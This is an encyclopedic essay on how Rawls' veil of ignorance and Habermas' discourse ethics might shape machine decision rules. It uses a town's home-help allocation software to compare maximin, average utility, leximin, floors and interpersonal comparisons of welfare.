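# Rawls' veil of ignorance and Habermas' discourse ethics in the design of machine decision procedures

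## The two theories, and three ways a machine could use them

The veil of ignorance and discourse ethics are two methods from twentieth-century philosophy for judging whether a rule is fair. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) made the veil of ignorance central to his theory of social justice, in which fair principles are those that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free argument. Both theories concern human societies, but researchers have since applied them to machine ethics, the study of which moral standards a machine's decisions should follow and how to build a machine that follows them.

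Suppose a town's social services use software to allocate 100 hours of home help a week, but applicants request 160. One applicant is bedridden and lives alone; more hours would make her days a little easier. Another is recovering from a hip operation and, with ten hours a week, would be back at work within a month. A third is a man whose daughter lives next door and will have to give up shifts at work if the software turns him down. The daughter is an affected party, meaning anyone with interests at stake in a decision or rule, even if, like her, they don't use the system. Somebody has to choose the software's rule. Maximising the total benefit would put the hip patient first, while prioritising whoever is worst off would favour the bedridden woman. Equal shares would leave everyone short. Each applicant can work out which rule suits them, so a vote among them would mostly reflect their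 own circumstances.

### Rawls: choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, deals with that last difficulty by taking the knowledge away. He starts from the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, but in his version people agree on principles for the "basic structure" of their society, rather than agreeing to join a society or obey a government. The basic structure includes the constitution, markets and property law, the family, and the other major institutions that shape what a person can expect from life. He calls the imagined situation in which people choose these principles, under fair conditions, the original position.

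Rawls calls the people in the original position the parties. They are equal, in that each can make proposals and give reasons on the same terms, and rational in the economist's narrow sense of choosing effective means to their ends. They are also mutually disinterested, meaning each wants to advance their own aims and takes no interest in anyone else's. Rawls assumed this because he wanted principles that would stand up without much goodwill, not because he thought people are like this. Once the veil lifts, a party may well discover that her aims include caring for others.

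Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know their class or status, their intelligence or strength, their values and plan of life, or whether they are cautious or fond of risk. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They keep their general knowledge of economics, politics and psychology. They know that goods are moderately scarce and that people make conflicting claims on them, since otherwise nobody would need principles of justice. Rawls gives the example of a man who, if he knew he was wealthy, might argue that taxes for welfare are unjust, and if he knew he was poor, would probably argue the reverse. If he does not know which he is, he has to look for a principle he could accept in either case.

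Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know what they want from life, so Rawls has them compare principles by the share of primary goods each would bring them. These goods are useful whatever a person's plans turn out to be: rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Davies, in *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*, explains the last of these as what a person needs to feel like an equal member of society. For an engineer, this may be the most attractive part of the theory, because it replaces happiness with things one can at least try to count.

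According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose their principles from a list of the major conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition. Rawls allows a conception on the list only if it is general (no proper names), universal in application, public, able to rank conflicting claims, and final. The publicity condition constrains software because the parties must judge a principle on the assumption that everyone will know it is in force, so they cannot use a rule that works only while people are unaware of it.

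Rawls argued that people behind the veil would settle on two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the widest set of basic liberties that everyone else can have too. These include the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience, personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. (In a later wording, which Davies reproduces, the set is "fully adequate" rather than the widest.) The second principle permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Positions that carry advantages must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must benefit the least advantaged members of society most, a condition called the difference principle. The first principle has strict priority, so no economic gain, however large, makes up for a loss of basic liberty. A machine rule that borrows only the difference principle therefore leaves out the principle Rawls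 ranked highest.

The difference principle selects the arrangement that gives the worst-off group the best prospects. It is easily misread as requiring equality, or as requiring only that everyone gain something. Rawls' own example compares entrepreneurs with unskilled workers. Suppose that, on an invented scale of expected primary goods, each has 10 under strict equality. A second arrangement gives entrepreneurs 16 and workers 13, because better prospects for entrepreneurs make the economy more productive. A third gives entrepreneurs 30 and workers 11. Both unequal arrangements leave everyone better off than equality does. The difference principle selects the second because it gives workers the most, although the third has a much larger total. Why the parties should care so much about the lowest position is disputed. Rawls thought that people with no basis for estimating probabilities would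 guard against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi started from a similar restriction on information and arrived at a utilitarian rule.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that the agreement in the original position is hypothetical, and a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original position creates no new obligations, but helps us work out what our existing convictions commit us to. If we already believe that wealth or talent should not influence the choice of principles, we can use the veil to see which principles follow from that belief.

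This reply depends on describing the choice correctly, and Rawls had a method for that too. He starts with conditions that seem weak and widely shared, and works out which principles follow. He then compares those principles with the moral judgements we are most confident of, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where the two conflict, he either changes the description of the original position or gives up the judgement, repeating this until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium and thought it provisional, since a new case can always upset it. He also conceded that the initial situation has indefinitely many variations, each with its own results. So an engineer who changes what the parties know, or which options they can choose from, has set a different problem and cannot simply reuse Rawls' solution.

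The town's software faces a more immediate obstacle, because Rawls wrote that neither principle applies to distributing particular goods to particular named people. His own example, someone deciding how to divide commodities among needy people they know, is almost the same case. The principles apply to institutions, and the "least advantaged" are the people who hold a typical social position. The example gets closer to the cases Rawls's principles cover if we ask about the standing rules of the whole home-help service and treat "bedridden and alone" as a position anyone might come to occupy. Even then, the service is one programme within a society, far from being its basic structure. Many machine decisions are like this, and a designer who cites Rawls for them is using an analogy.

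Contractualism, the view that an act or rule is right if one can justify it to each person affected, is often a better fit. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the test is that no one could reasonably reject the act or rule. The view belongs to the same family as Rawls' theory, and Rawls suggested that the contract idea could extend from justice to most of ethics, under the name "rightness as fairness". Scanlon doesn't use the veil. The people in his test know who they are and what burdens a rule would place on them, and they look for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably refuse. The test can therefore apply to a single decision about a single patient.

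### Habermas: testing a norm in argument

Habermas begins with what people do when they talk to each other. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), his central distinction is between two ways of getting others to go along with something. In strategic action, a person pursues their own ends by trying to influence others. In communicative action, people coordinate by reaching an understanding that each is free to refuse. If a case worker at the town's social services wants the hip patient to give up two of his hours, she can act strategically by hinting that awkward clients slip down the list. Or she can act communicatively by telling him that a woman has just come home from hospital and needs the hours more, and leaving him free to say no and ask why.

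When she gives him the reason, she implicitly vouches for three things, which Habermas calls validity claims. The first is truth, that there is such a woman and she needs the hours. The second is normative rightness, that the office is entitled to ask this of him. The third is sincerity, that she means what she says and is not covering for a budget cut. The patient can challenge any of these, and she owes him an answer. Habermas held that every utterance raises all three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* finds his argument for exactly three question-begging, and reports that most commentators think he failed to prove that strategic talk is parasitic on communicative talk. Some of those critics still find the distinction useful, and the machine proposals need little more than the difference between a system that steers people towards a conclusion and one that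 gives them reasons they can reject.

Most of the time people let validity claims pass. When somebody disputes one and ordinary conversation cannot repair the disagreement, they have to stop and argue it out, and it is this argument that Habermas calls discourse. It has conditions. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, names the four he considers most important:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded.
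- All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
- Participants must mean what they say.
- Communication is free of coercion, external or internal, so that only the better reasons move anyone to a yes or a no.

Habermas claims that anyone who argues in earnest already takes these ideals for granted, so he is not recommending ideals of his own invention. For example, a chairman who sends half a meeting home and then announces that the meeting was convinced undermines his own claim. An earlier list, which Habermas borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, specifies that equal opportunity means everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs.

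This leads Habermas to two principles. The discourse principle, (D), is that a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". (D) describes a valid norm but not how to argue for one. The universalisation principle, (U), supplies the rule of argument. Under (U), a norm is valid when all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects and side effects of its "general observance" on the interests and value-orientations of "each individual".

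In (U), "general observance" means that we judge a norm by what happens when everybody follows it. "Each individual" rules out adding up gains and losses across people, so a large benefit to the hip patient does not by itself outweigh the bedridden woman's refusal. Acceptance must rest on reasons everyone finds convincing, which Habermas distinguishes from a contract that each party signs because it suits them. A bargain in which the applicants trade hours until nobody can do better would therefore fail, even if all of them signed it.

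Habermas also revised both principles over time, so it matters which version a designer uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1983 version of (U) required that people prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives. Later versions dropped this comparison and considered people's value-orientations as well as their interests. A rule for home help that everyone could tolerate, but most would trade for a known alternative, therefore fails under the 1983 wording but may pass under the later one. In the 1990s, Habermas also widened (D) to cover all norms of action, including legal ones, and kept (U) for morality.

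Neither principle contains a rule for dividing anything. The participants bring the candidate norms, and discourse only determines which are valid. They must then discuss how a valid norm applies to a particular case, a problem for which Habermas relied on the legal scholar Klaus Günther. Unlike Rawls' procedure, which ends in two principles that can be written down, Habermas' provides a test that the participants must carry out themselves.

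The two theories differ most sharply over who does the reasoning. The veil removes everything that tells the parties apart, so the same arguments convince them all, and Rawls concluded that one can view their agreement "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". He imagined a referee carrying proposals between the parties, then remarked that the referee was superfluous. This kind of justification is monological, meaning that one reasoner can work it out alone. Habermas wants it to be dialogical, reached in actual exchange between those concerned. He objects that Kant assumed each person could imagine their way into everyone else's situation, an objection that also bears on Rawls, with whom he debated the matter in print in 1995. That assumption may work among people who live much alike, but where lives and worldviews differ, Habermas argues, each person has to test the norm from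 their own understanding of themselves and the world. Yet in his own formula a valid norm "could" meet with acceptance, whether or not anyone has yet been asked. He also allows for a person who must judge alone, though under a heavier burden of justification than Kant's test imposes. Whether most machine versions of Habermas still count as discourse ethics depends on how much of the conversation one may imagine or predict.

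### Three uses in a machine

The people a machine affects disagree about morality, so a company that built in a single moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who holds another. Rawls and Habermas appeal to designers because they offer procedures for finding terms that such people could share. Proposals for machines fall into three main types, depending on who carries out the procedure.

Designers can work out in advance what the parties in the original position would choose, then write the answer into the machine as a fixed rule or a training objective. The town's software would store an estimate of how badly off each applicant is and assign every hour so as to raise the lowest score. It would only compare numbers, without simulating a veil or a discussion. A Rawlsian rule for self-driving cars in unavoidable collisions works this way, as does a training method that protects whichever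 group a model serves worst. Such a design is sound only if the parties really would choose that rule for that kind of case and the numbers measure something like primary goods, and both questions have to be settled outside the machine. Discourse ethics is poorly suited to this use, because there is nothing to program until people have argued and settled on a norm.

People can instead use the procedure themselves to choose the machine's principles. The town might describe the competing rules to a group of residents and have them choose before they learn which applicant's place they will occupy. Or it might bring applicants, carers and taxpayers together to argue under Habermas' conditions. The software then follows whatever they decide. This way, actual people have at least agreed to something. But an experimenter can hide only a participant's role in the scenario. Participants still know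 their own age, income, religion and appetite for risk, all of which Rawls' veil covers. A discussion is weak in a different way, because it leaves out the people who were not in the room, and the daughter next door could easily be one of them.

The machine can also carry out the procedure itself. A language model might reason as a party behind the veil, or collect statements from all the applicants and draft the rule it predicts they would accept. Rawls' theory seems well suited to this, since it needs only one reasoner and he insisted that it must make no difference who takes up the standpoint. Whether a model trained on the writing of people who knew who they were can reason as if it lacked such knowledge is an empirical question. For Habermas, the difficulty is conceptual. A prediction that people would agree is a claim about them, which they are entitled to dispute, and it is unclear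 what it would mean for a model to satisfy the sincerity condition. A system that only drafts proposals for people to debate and vote on carries out less of the procedure, because people still decide whether to accept them.

A system may combine these uses, and people may then have agreed to less of it than its designers suppose. If the town's residents choose "worst off first" and engineers then turn that phrase into a score based on age, diagnosis and household size, the residents have agreed to the principle but not yet to the score.

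## From the veil of ignorance to a decision rule

Suppose the town is choosing between two policies for home help, and under either one applicants fall into three groups of equal size. On an invented scale of primary goods, policy A gives the groups 10, 10 and 10, while policy B gives them 9, 40 and 41. The veil hides which group each person will be in, but it doesn't settle whether a certain 10 is better than a gamble on 9, 40 or 41, so the software needs a rule for deciding. Maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome, selects A because 10 is more than 9. The average-utility rule, which chooses the option with the highest mean welfare, selects B by 30 to 10. Philosophers and economists have used a veil of ignorance to argue for each rule.

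### Rawls' conditions for maximin

Rawls did not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general. He thought it plausible when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no reliable way of estimating how probable the outcomes are.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

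Rawls argued that the original position meets all three. The parties have no basis for guessing what their society is like or where they will end up in it. His two principles already secure a satisfactory minimum, so there may be little reason to try for more. A utilitarian society might justify serious losses of liberty, perhaps even serfdom, if the total benefit were large enough.

Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions whose payoffs, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances the chooser cannot control. The first pays −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Maximin selects the third. But if the circumstances are equally likely, the third also has the highest average (6.3, against 4.3 for each of the others), so the example gives no reason to prefer maximin to maximizing the average. The two rules select different policies when the choice is between A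 and B, but there the last two conditions look doubtful. To meet them, someone sure of 10 would have to be almost indifferent to getting 40 and find 9 nearly unbearable. That could be true if something important lies between 9 and 10, such as being able to stay in one's own home. Otherwise, Rawls' conditions give no reason to use maximin here.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi published his version of the argument in 1953, four years before Rawls' first paper on the subject. Rawls retells it as a story about a newcomer who must choose which of several societies to join. If she knows her own abilities, she can estimate her chance pᵢ of reaching each position, multiply it by the utility uᵢ of that position, and join the society where the sum Σpᵢuᵢ is highest. Now take away what she knows about her abilities and prospects, and then even her knowledge of her own preferences. She assumes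 that she is equally likely to turn out to be any of the society's n members, complete with that person's preferences, talents and place. Her expected utility is then

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the society's average utility. So a chooser who cares only about her own prospects ends up choosing as a utilitarian would, provided that one person's utility is comparable with another's.

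In 1955 Harsanyi added a theorem that does not rely on the veil. It assumes that each person's preferences, and those of an impartial observer, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The observer must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the weights are equal if the observer treats everyone alike. The usual objection is that utilities of this kind represent people's choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces this objection to the economist Amartya Sen.

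### Why Rawls denies the parties probabilities

Harsanyi's newcomer relies on the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities count as equally likely when no evidence favors any of them. Rawls assumes that the parties would give little weight to probabilities obtained this way. He thinks a probability should rest on knowledge of particular facts, and the parties have none. They cannot even list the societies they might find themselves in. They also have to defend their choice to their descendants, and people are less willing to gamble for their descendants than for themselves.

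Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, thinks Rawls missed a better reason to reject the principle of assigning equal chances, which is that it leads to contradictions when people apply it without restriction. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who did not know the size of the groups under policy B might sort the outcomes into "badly off" and "comfortable" and put the chance of the 9 at a half, whereas counting three groups makes it a third. But Hubin also points out that rejecting equal chances does not establish maximin. There are many other rules for choosing in ignorance, including the opposite rule of picking the option whose best outcome is highest, and Rawls still has to show why pessimism is reasonable.

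A town's engineers usually know more than Rawls' parties do. They have records of how many applicants are in each group, so leaving those frequencies out of the calculation is a choice that needs a moral reason. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two theorists disagreed about this moral question and that neither made a technical mistake. On this reading, Harsanyi uses equal chances to build in impersonality, by adding up everyone's utility, while Rawls excludes probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later came to think that the lack of probabilities matters little to his argument and that the other two conditions are the crucial ones.

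The average-utility rule is also less reckless than it first appears. If the numbers in the example measure goods rather than utility, a cautious chooser will count the 9 for more than its share. Rawls conceded that with enough aversion to risk, the average-utility rule comes close to the difference principle in economic matters. Economists often model such caution with constant relative risk aversion, where the utility of an amount x is x^(1−r)/(1−r) and a higher coefficient r means more caution. (At r = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of x.) For a chooser with equal chances of each place, policy B is worth as much as the following certain amounts:

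| Coefficient r | Certain amount equal in value to policy B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 11.8 |
| 11.4 | 10.0 |

The chooser prefers A only when r exceeds about 11.4. Someone that cautious would value an even chance of 10 or 20 at about 10.7. That is hard to call a normal attitude to risk, and Rawls wanted his argument to assume only a normal one. As r rises without limit, the value of B falls towards 9 and the average-utility rule approaches maximin. An engineer who sets r therefore chooses a point between Harsanyi and Rawls, and the veil does not determine which point.

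### Harsanyi's objection and the continuity axiom

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, a person who followed it would turn down a much better job if taking it meant getting on a plane, because the plane might crash. Rawls had already raised a similar problem himself. Maximin always selects a gamble that pays 1/n or 1 over one that pays 0 or n, even when n is a million and the guaranteed gain is a millionth of a unit. The difference principle seems to have the same fault, since it could make the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny.

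Rawls replied that such choices do not come up in a real society. He argued that equal liberty, open opportunities and a competitive economy keep large inequalities from persisting, and that nobody can combine benefits across social positions however they like. Allocation software lacks these limits, because it may be able to combine benefits in almost any way. It could easily face an option that gives the worst-off applicant one minute less help a week and everyone else several more hours.

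The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends maximin differently, arguing that even if the rule is foolish in most situations, it can be right for the original position, where the parties make a single, permanent choice with everything at stake. People who are not especially timid still insure their houses. Even a natural gambler should be careful here, since he might be born into a repressive society that never lets him gamble. This is a good defence of Rawls, but it gives little support for using maximin in a machine, whose rule usually applies to thousands of small cases and can be changed later.

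Rawls himself is quite favourable to the average for decisions of that sort. He considers an argument, adapted from the economist Francis Edgeworth, that maximising utility on each occasion will serve everyone best over many occasions. He rejects it for the basic structure because it holds only if decisions have small, independent effects and people move between positions more or less at random. He allows that it might support utility as a standard for "lesser questions of policy". A system that assigns lifts in an office block roughly meets these conditions, since anyone who waits today is likely to be served sooner tomorrow. The home-help system does not, because the bedridden woman will be near the bottom every week.

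Daskal locates the central disagreement in the continuity axiom, an assumption of decision theory that seldom attracts much attention. Suppose someone prefers P to Q, and Q to R. Continuity requires that some gamble between P and R be exactly as good for them as having Q for certain. In symbols, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 for which

p × u(P) + (1 − p) × u(R) = u(Q)

Together with another standard axiom, this implies that a small enough risk of R is worth taking for the chance of P, however terrible R is. Let P be a high income, Q a modest one and R the loss of one's freedom of conscience. Harsanyi's chooser will accept some tiny risk of losing that freedom to get the higher income. Rawls thought that anyone who would bargain like this does not understand what it is to have serious convictions.

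Daskal thinks a Rawlsian would naturally reply by rejecting continuity, but doubts that this achieves much. People risk death for modest benefits when they cross roads or take planes. Daskal thinks it would even make sense to take a headache pill that might wreck one's plans to become a philosopher, if the chance were small enough. Daskal concludes that denying continuity may support part of Rawls' first principle, which protects basic liberties, but does not save the difference principle.

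The example of policies A and B helps to explain why. Suppose no gain can compensate for the risk of falling below a certain point on the scale. If that point is 9.5, the chooser must take A, because B has a one-in-three chance of falling below it. If it is 8, neither policy can fall below it, and the chooser may take B for its higher average. A break in continuity therefore supports a floor, but maximin is a much stronger requirement.

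### Floors and ties

In 1973, the philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a rule of this kind, which guarantees everyone a minimum and maximises utility beyond that. With a minimum of 8, the rule selects B. Hubin argues that Rawls' second condition cannot rule out Hare's proposal. If the parties badly want the minimum and care little for anything more, any rule that secures the minimum first will satisfy them.

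Hubin also doubts that the parties would care so little about gains above the minimum. For the argument to work, each extra unit above the minimum would have to be worth at least as much as all later units combined, yet most people consider a $5,000 raise considerably better than a $500 one. Setting the minimum very high makes the assumption more believable, but then no policy may be able to guarantee that minimum. I find no way around this dilemma in the three conditions themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that maximin is not rational even in the original position when the alternatives already protect liberties, opportunities and a social minimum.

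Rawls therefore needs other arguments for the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and defends the standard without the rule. One of his arguments is about what he called the strains of commitment. The parties must choose principles they could willingly live by wherever they end up, and people at the bottom of a utilitarian society would find it hard to accept a worse life so that luckier people could have a better one. The strain is severe if they lose their liberty or livelihood. But under policy B, the worst-off group gives up one point while the others gain thirty or more, which many people could probably accept.

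Someone has to choose where to set the floor, and Hubin notes that a scholar and a competitive yachtsman need very different amounts to carry out their plans. The rule also doesn't settle the choice when every option leaves someone below the floor, which may well happen in a town with 100 hours of help and requests for 160. The designer then needs a second rule, which could be maximin.

Maximin can also produce ties. If a policy C gives the three groups 10, 25 and 30, its worst outcome equals A's, so maximin ranks the two equally, although nobody does worse under C and two groups do much better. Leximin, which Rawls adopted for the difference principle, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It ranks C above A because C's second-worst outcome is 25 and A's is 10. It still ranks A above B because their worst outcomes already differ.

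Breaking ties in this way can sacrifice a large gain for a small one. In one of Hubin's examples, the choice is between (5, 6, 8) and (5, 5, 36). Leximin selects the first because it gives one more unit to the middle position, even though it gives 28 fewer to the top. If 5 is already an adequate minimum, and people care little about getting more, it is hard to see why that one unit should decide the choice. Hubin infers that Rawls cannot have been relying on the second condition.

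### Whether the principles apply to machine decisions

Even a sound argument for the difference principle would not show that a machine should follow it, since Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society. He warned that they might not work for private associations or smaller groups. When people are to share goods they did not produce and have no prior claims on, he thought it natural to divide by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. A machine that hands out donated goods to strangers would face this kind of case. The town's 100 hours do not quite fit it, because the applicants are fellow citizens who have helped to pay for the service.

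The most direct reply is *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022). Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that society's major institutions consist of people and technology working together, and that AI now shapes how some of them distribute benefits and burdens. Rawls had two grounds for subjecting an institution to principles of justice, and Gabriel thinks both apply to some AI systems. The first is that the institution helps to maintain "background justice", which means preventing many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that undermine people's equal standing. Systems that decide on credit, insurance or welfare now help to do this. The second is that the institution profoundly and pervasively affects people's life chances, as an algorithm does when it helps decide who gets bail.

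Gabriel's clearest cases of systems within the basic structure are those used in criminal justice, welfare, housing, credit, insurance, education and hiring. Search engines and recommendation systems probably affect people profoundly enough to qualify, but their role in background justice is unclear. Systems outside the basic structure must still be compatible with just institutions, but they need not themselves maximise the position of the worst-off.

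Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, applies Rawls' principles more widely, to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. She argues, much as Gabriel does, that such organisations profoundly affect people's lives, can limit their ability to act as free and equal persons, and help to secure fair background conditions. These reasons are convincing for a bank or a welfare office but much weaker for a company whose software sorts holiday photographs, and Rawls' warning about private associations still applies to such a company.

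Both replies work best for standing systems that govern access to important goods. They do not apply the difference principle to each output of such a system. Rawls thought it a mistake to require every transaction to be just when considered alone, because the whole arrangement is what should be judged. A Rawlsian would therefore ask whether a credit system's design leaves the least advantaged better off than the available alternatives would. The system might pass that test while refusing a loan to a poor applicant who could not repay it. Both arguments apply to a single manoeuvre by a robot, or one answer from a chatbot, only if we treat it as an instance of a general policy and judge the policy.

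### What comes before the difference principle

Rawls' principles, where they apply, apply in a fixed order, which Westerstrand keeps in a set of guidelines for AI. The guidelines first require developers and deployers to ensure that a system does not threaten anyone's basic liberties, including freedom of thought, political rights, the integrity of the person and the rule of law. Next, the system must not damage people's opportunities. If it helps allocate jobs or education, its makers must deal with bias in the data and the algorithm and explain its results, and if they cannot, nobody should use it for that purpose. Finally, any inequalities the system affects must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

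Because the principles are ordered, Westerstrand would forbid mass surveillance even if it benefited the least advantaged. Under the last principle, a lending system that respects liberties and corrects its biases still fails if it mainly enriches the bank's shareholders and does nothing for the least advantaged. But the guidelines are not ready to program. Westerstrand acknowledges that they lack metrics, that the least advantaged are difficult to identify, and that liberties can conflict, as when surveillance might prevent assaults.

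Most machine rules presented as Rawlsian drop the first two stages and keep only the instruction to raise the lowest score. This is an odd choice because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls used the maximin argument mainly to support basic liberties and fair opportunity, and relied on other arguments for the difference principle. His answer to the penny-and-billion objection also assumed that the earlier principles were already in force. A more faithful version of the town's software would first discard any policy that depended on secretly monitoring applicants, then any that gave some of them a worse chance because of their race or class, and only then compare how the worst off fare under the remaining policies.

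## What a system must know about the people it affects

The town's software cannot put the worst-off applicants first until someone has told it whom to compare and how to measure their situations. Sen, in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, observes that every method of collective choice uses some kinds of information and ignores others. Majority voting, for example, counts votes but takes no notice of how poor the voters are or how strongly they feel. The approaches described so far also need different things:

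| Approach | Who must be on the list | Thing compared | Comparisons between persons | Must people speak for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference principle | Typical social positions | Primary goods | Levels | No |
| Maximin over individuals | Every affected party | Welfare, or odds of survival | Levels | No |
| Average-utility rule | Every affected party | Welfare | Gains and losses | No |
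| Scanlon's contractualism | Everyone who would bear a burden under some rule | Claims against each rule | Which of two claims is stronger | No, if someone else can state their claims fairly |
| Discourse ethics | Everyone affected, with a chance to reply | Reasons in people's own words | Whatever the participants accept in argument | Yes |

Designers can easily get the list of affected parties wrong. The town has a record of everyone who applied for help, but the daughter who lives next door to her father did not apply. An average that leaves her out undervalues his hours of help, because they also let her keep her shifts at work. The difference principle applies to social positions rather than named individuals, so the engineers have to decide which positions to recognise, and grouping people differently can change who counts as worst off.

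A system that uses odds of survival still faces the problem of comparing people. A 10 per cent chance is the same number for everyone, but losing ten percentage points may not matter equally to someone of 85 and someone of 20.

### Levels, gains and losses

When we say that Ann is worse off than Ben, we compare their levels of welfare. When we say that Ann would gain more than Ben would lose, we compare a gain with a loss, which may be possible without knowing who is worse off. In 1970 Sen worked out which rules need which kind of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains his method by analogy with converting centimetres to inches, which changes the numbers but not the lengths. We can likewise ask which changes to people's welfare scores preserve the real information in them. A rule that relies only on that information must pick the same option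 before and after such a change.

Suppose option X gives Ann 2 and Ben 4, while option Y gives Ann 6 and Ben 1. The table applies two rules to these scores and to three altered versions of them. (For a fixed group of people, the highest sum and the highest average always pick the same option.)

| Scores for Ann and Ben | X | Y | Highest sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 4) | (6, 1) | Y, by 7 to 6 | X, by 2 to 1 |
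| Ben's scores plus 4 | (2, 8) | (6, 5) | Y, by 11 to 10 | Y, by 5 to 2 |
| Base-2 logarithms of the original scores | (1, 2) | (2.58, 0) | X, by 3 to 2.58 | X, by 1 to 0 |
| Ben's original scores times 10 | (2, 40) | (6, 10) | X, by 42 to 16 | Y, by 6 to 2 |

If 4 is added to each of Ben's scores, Y still has the higher sum, because Ann still gains 4 and Ben still loses 3 in moving from X to Y. But maximin switches to Y, because the lowest score is now Ann's under X. So if the town doesn't know where Ben's scale starts, it can use the sum but not maximin. Taking logarithms of the original scores changes the result for the sum instead. Ann's gain shrinks to 1.58 and Ben's loss to 2, so X now has the higher sum. Maximin still selects X, because it uses only the order of the four scores, which stays the same. So if the town can tell who is worse off but not by how much, it can use maximin but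 has no basis for adding scores.

The last row, where Ben's scores may be on a different scale, reverses the results of both rules. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that ranks them whatever scores people have. The rule should follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only the scores for those two, and not let one person's preferences always decide the ranking. Without comparisons between people, no such rule exists, even if we know exactly how much each person gains or loses on their own scale. This is Sen's extension of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Baccelli (2022) sets out both results in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*.

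Engineers can avoid the theorem's result by relaxing one of its conditions. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for people who design automatic control systems, suggests measuring each person's gain over a benchmark, such as receiving no service, and multiplying the gains together. If the benchmark is 0 for both Ann and Ben, X scores 8 and Y scores 6. Multiplying Ben's scores by 10 changes these products to 80 and 60, so X still wins. But the ranking of X and Y now depends on a third situation, the benchmark. If receiving no service would leave Ben at −5 instead of 0, the products are 18 and 36, and Y wins. Baccelli argues that relaxing the condition in this way introduces some comparison between persons, so the old view that social choice needs such comparisons is roughly right.

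Hall and colleagues also describe a way to derive maximin without Rawls' cautious parties. If a designer can only rank people from worst off to best off, and accepts a few standard conditions, each remaining rule depends on a single place in the ranking, such as the lowest or the median. If the designer also requires that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided it leaves their order unchanged, only the rule based on the lowest place remains, which is maximin. This gives a town with crude data a reason to use maximin that doesn't apply to a town with good data.

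However, good data would not settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi, because the choice between leximin and the utilitarian sum is a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem for cases where levels, gains and losses are all comparable. Under several further conditions of fairness and consistency, the only rules left are leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum except perhaps when totals tie.

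The compromises between them require different information about people. Counting how many people fall below a floor requires only that the floor mean the same thing for everyone, but maximising utility above it also requires comparable gains and losses. Rules that give extra weight to people at lower levels require a meaningful zero. For instance, adding up the logarithms of people's scores selects X on the original scores but Y if both people's scores go up by 4, so an engineer who uses such a rule has to know what a score of zero means.

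Hall and colleagues ask designers to state the level of comparison they assume in a system's specification. The designers of the town's software would write down that it treats one point on the need scale as equally important for every applicant, which would at least give applicants a specific assumption to dispute.

### Where the numbers come from

How far we can compare people depends on what the scores measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons are hardest to justify for felt happiness, which each person experiences only in their own case. Comparisons of resources and primary goods are easier to justify, but a designer who combines income, opportunities and self-respect into one score still has to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

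Asking each applicant to rate every option from 0 to 10 does not make their ratings comparable, because one person's 10 may be bliss and another's mild relief. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), a theoretical study of AI policymaking, assumes that people scale their reports in a similar way and gives the same warning. If we stipulate that getting one's favourite option counts equally for everyone, people with expensive tastes have a claim to more, and people who have learned to expect little seem content with little.

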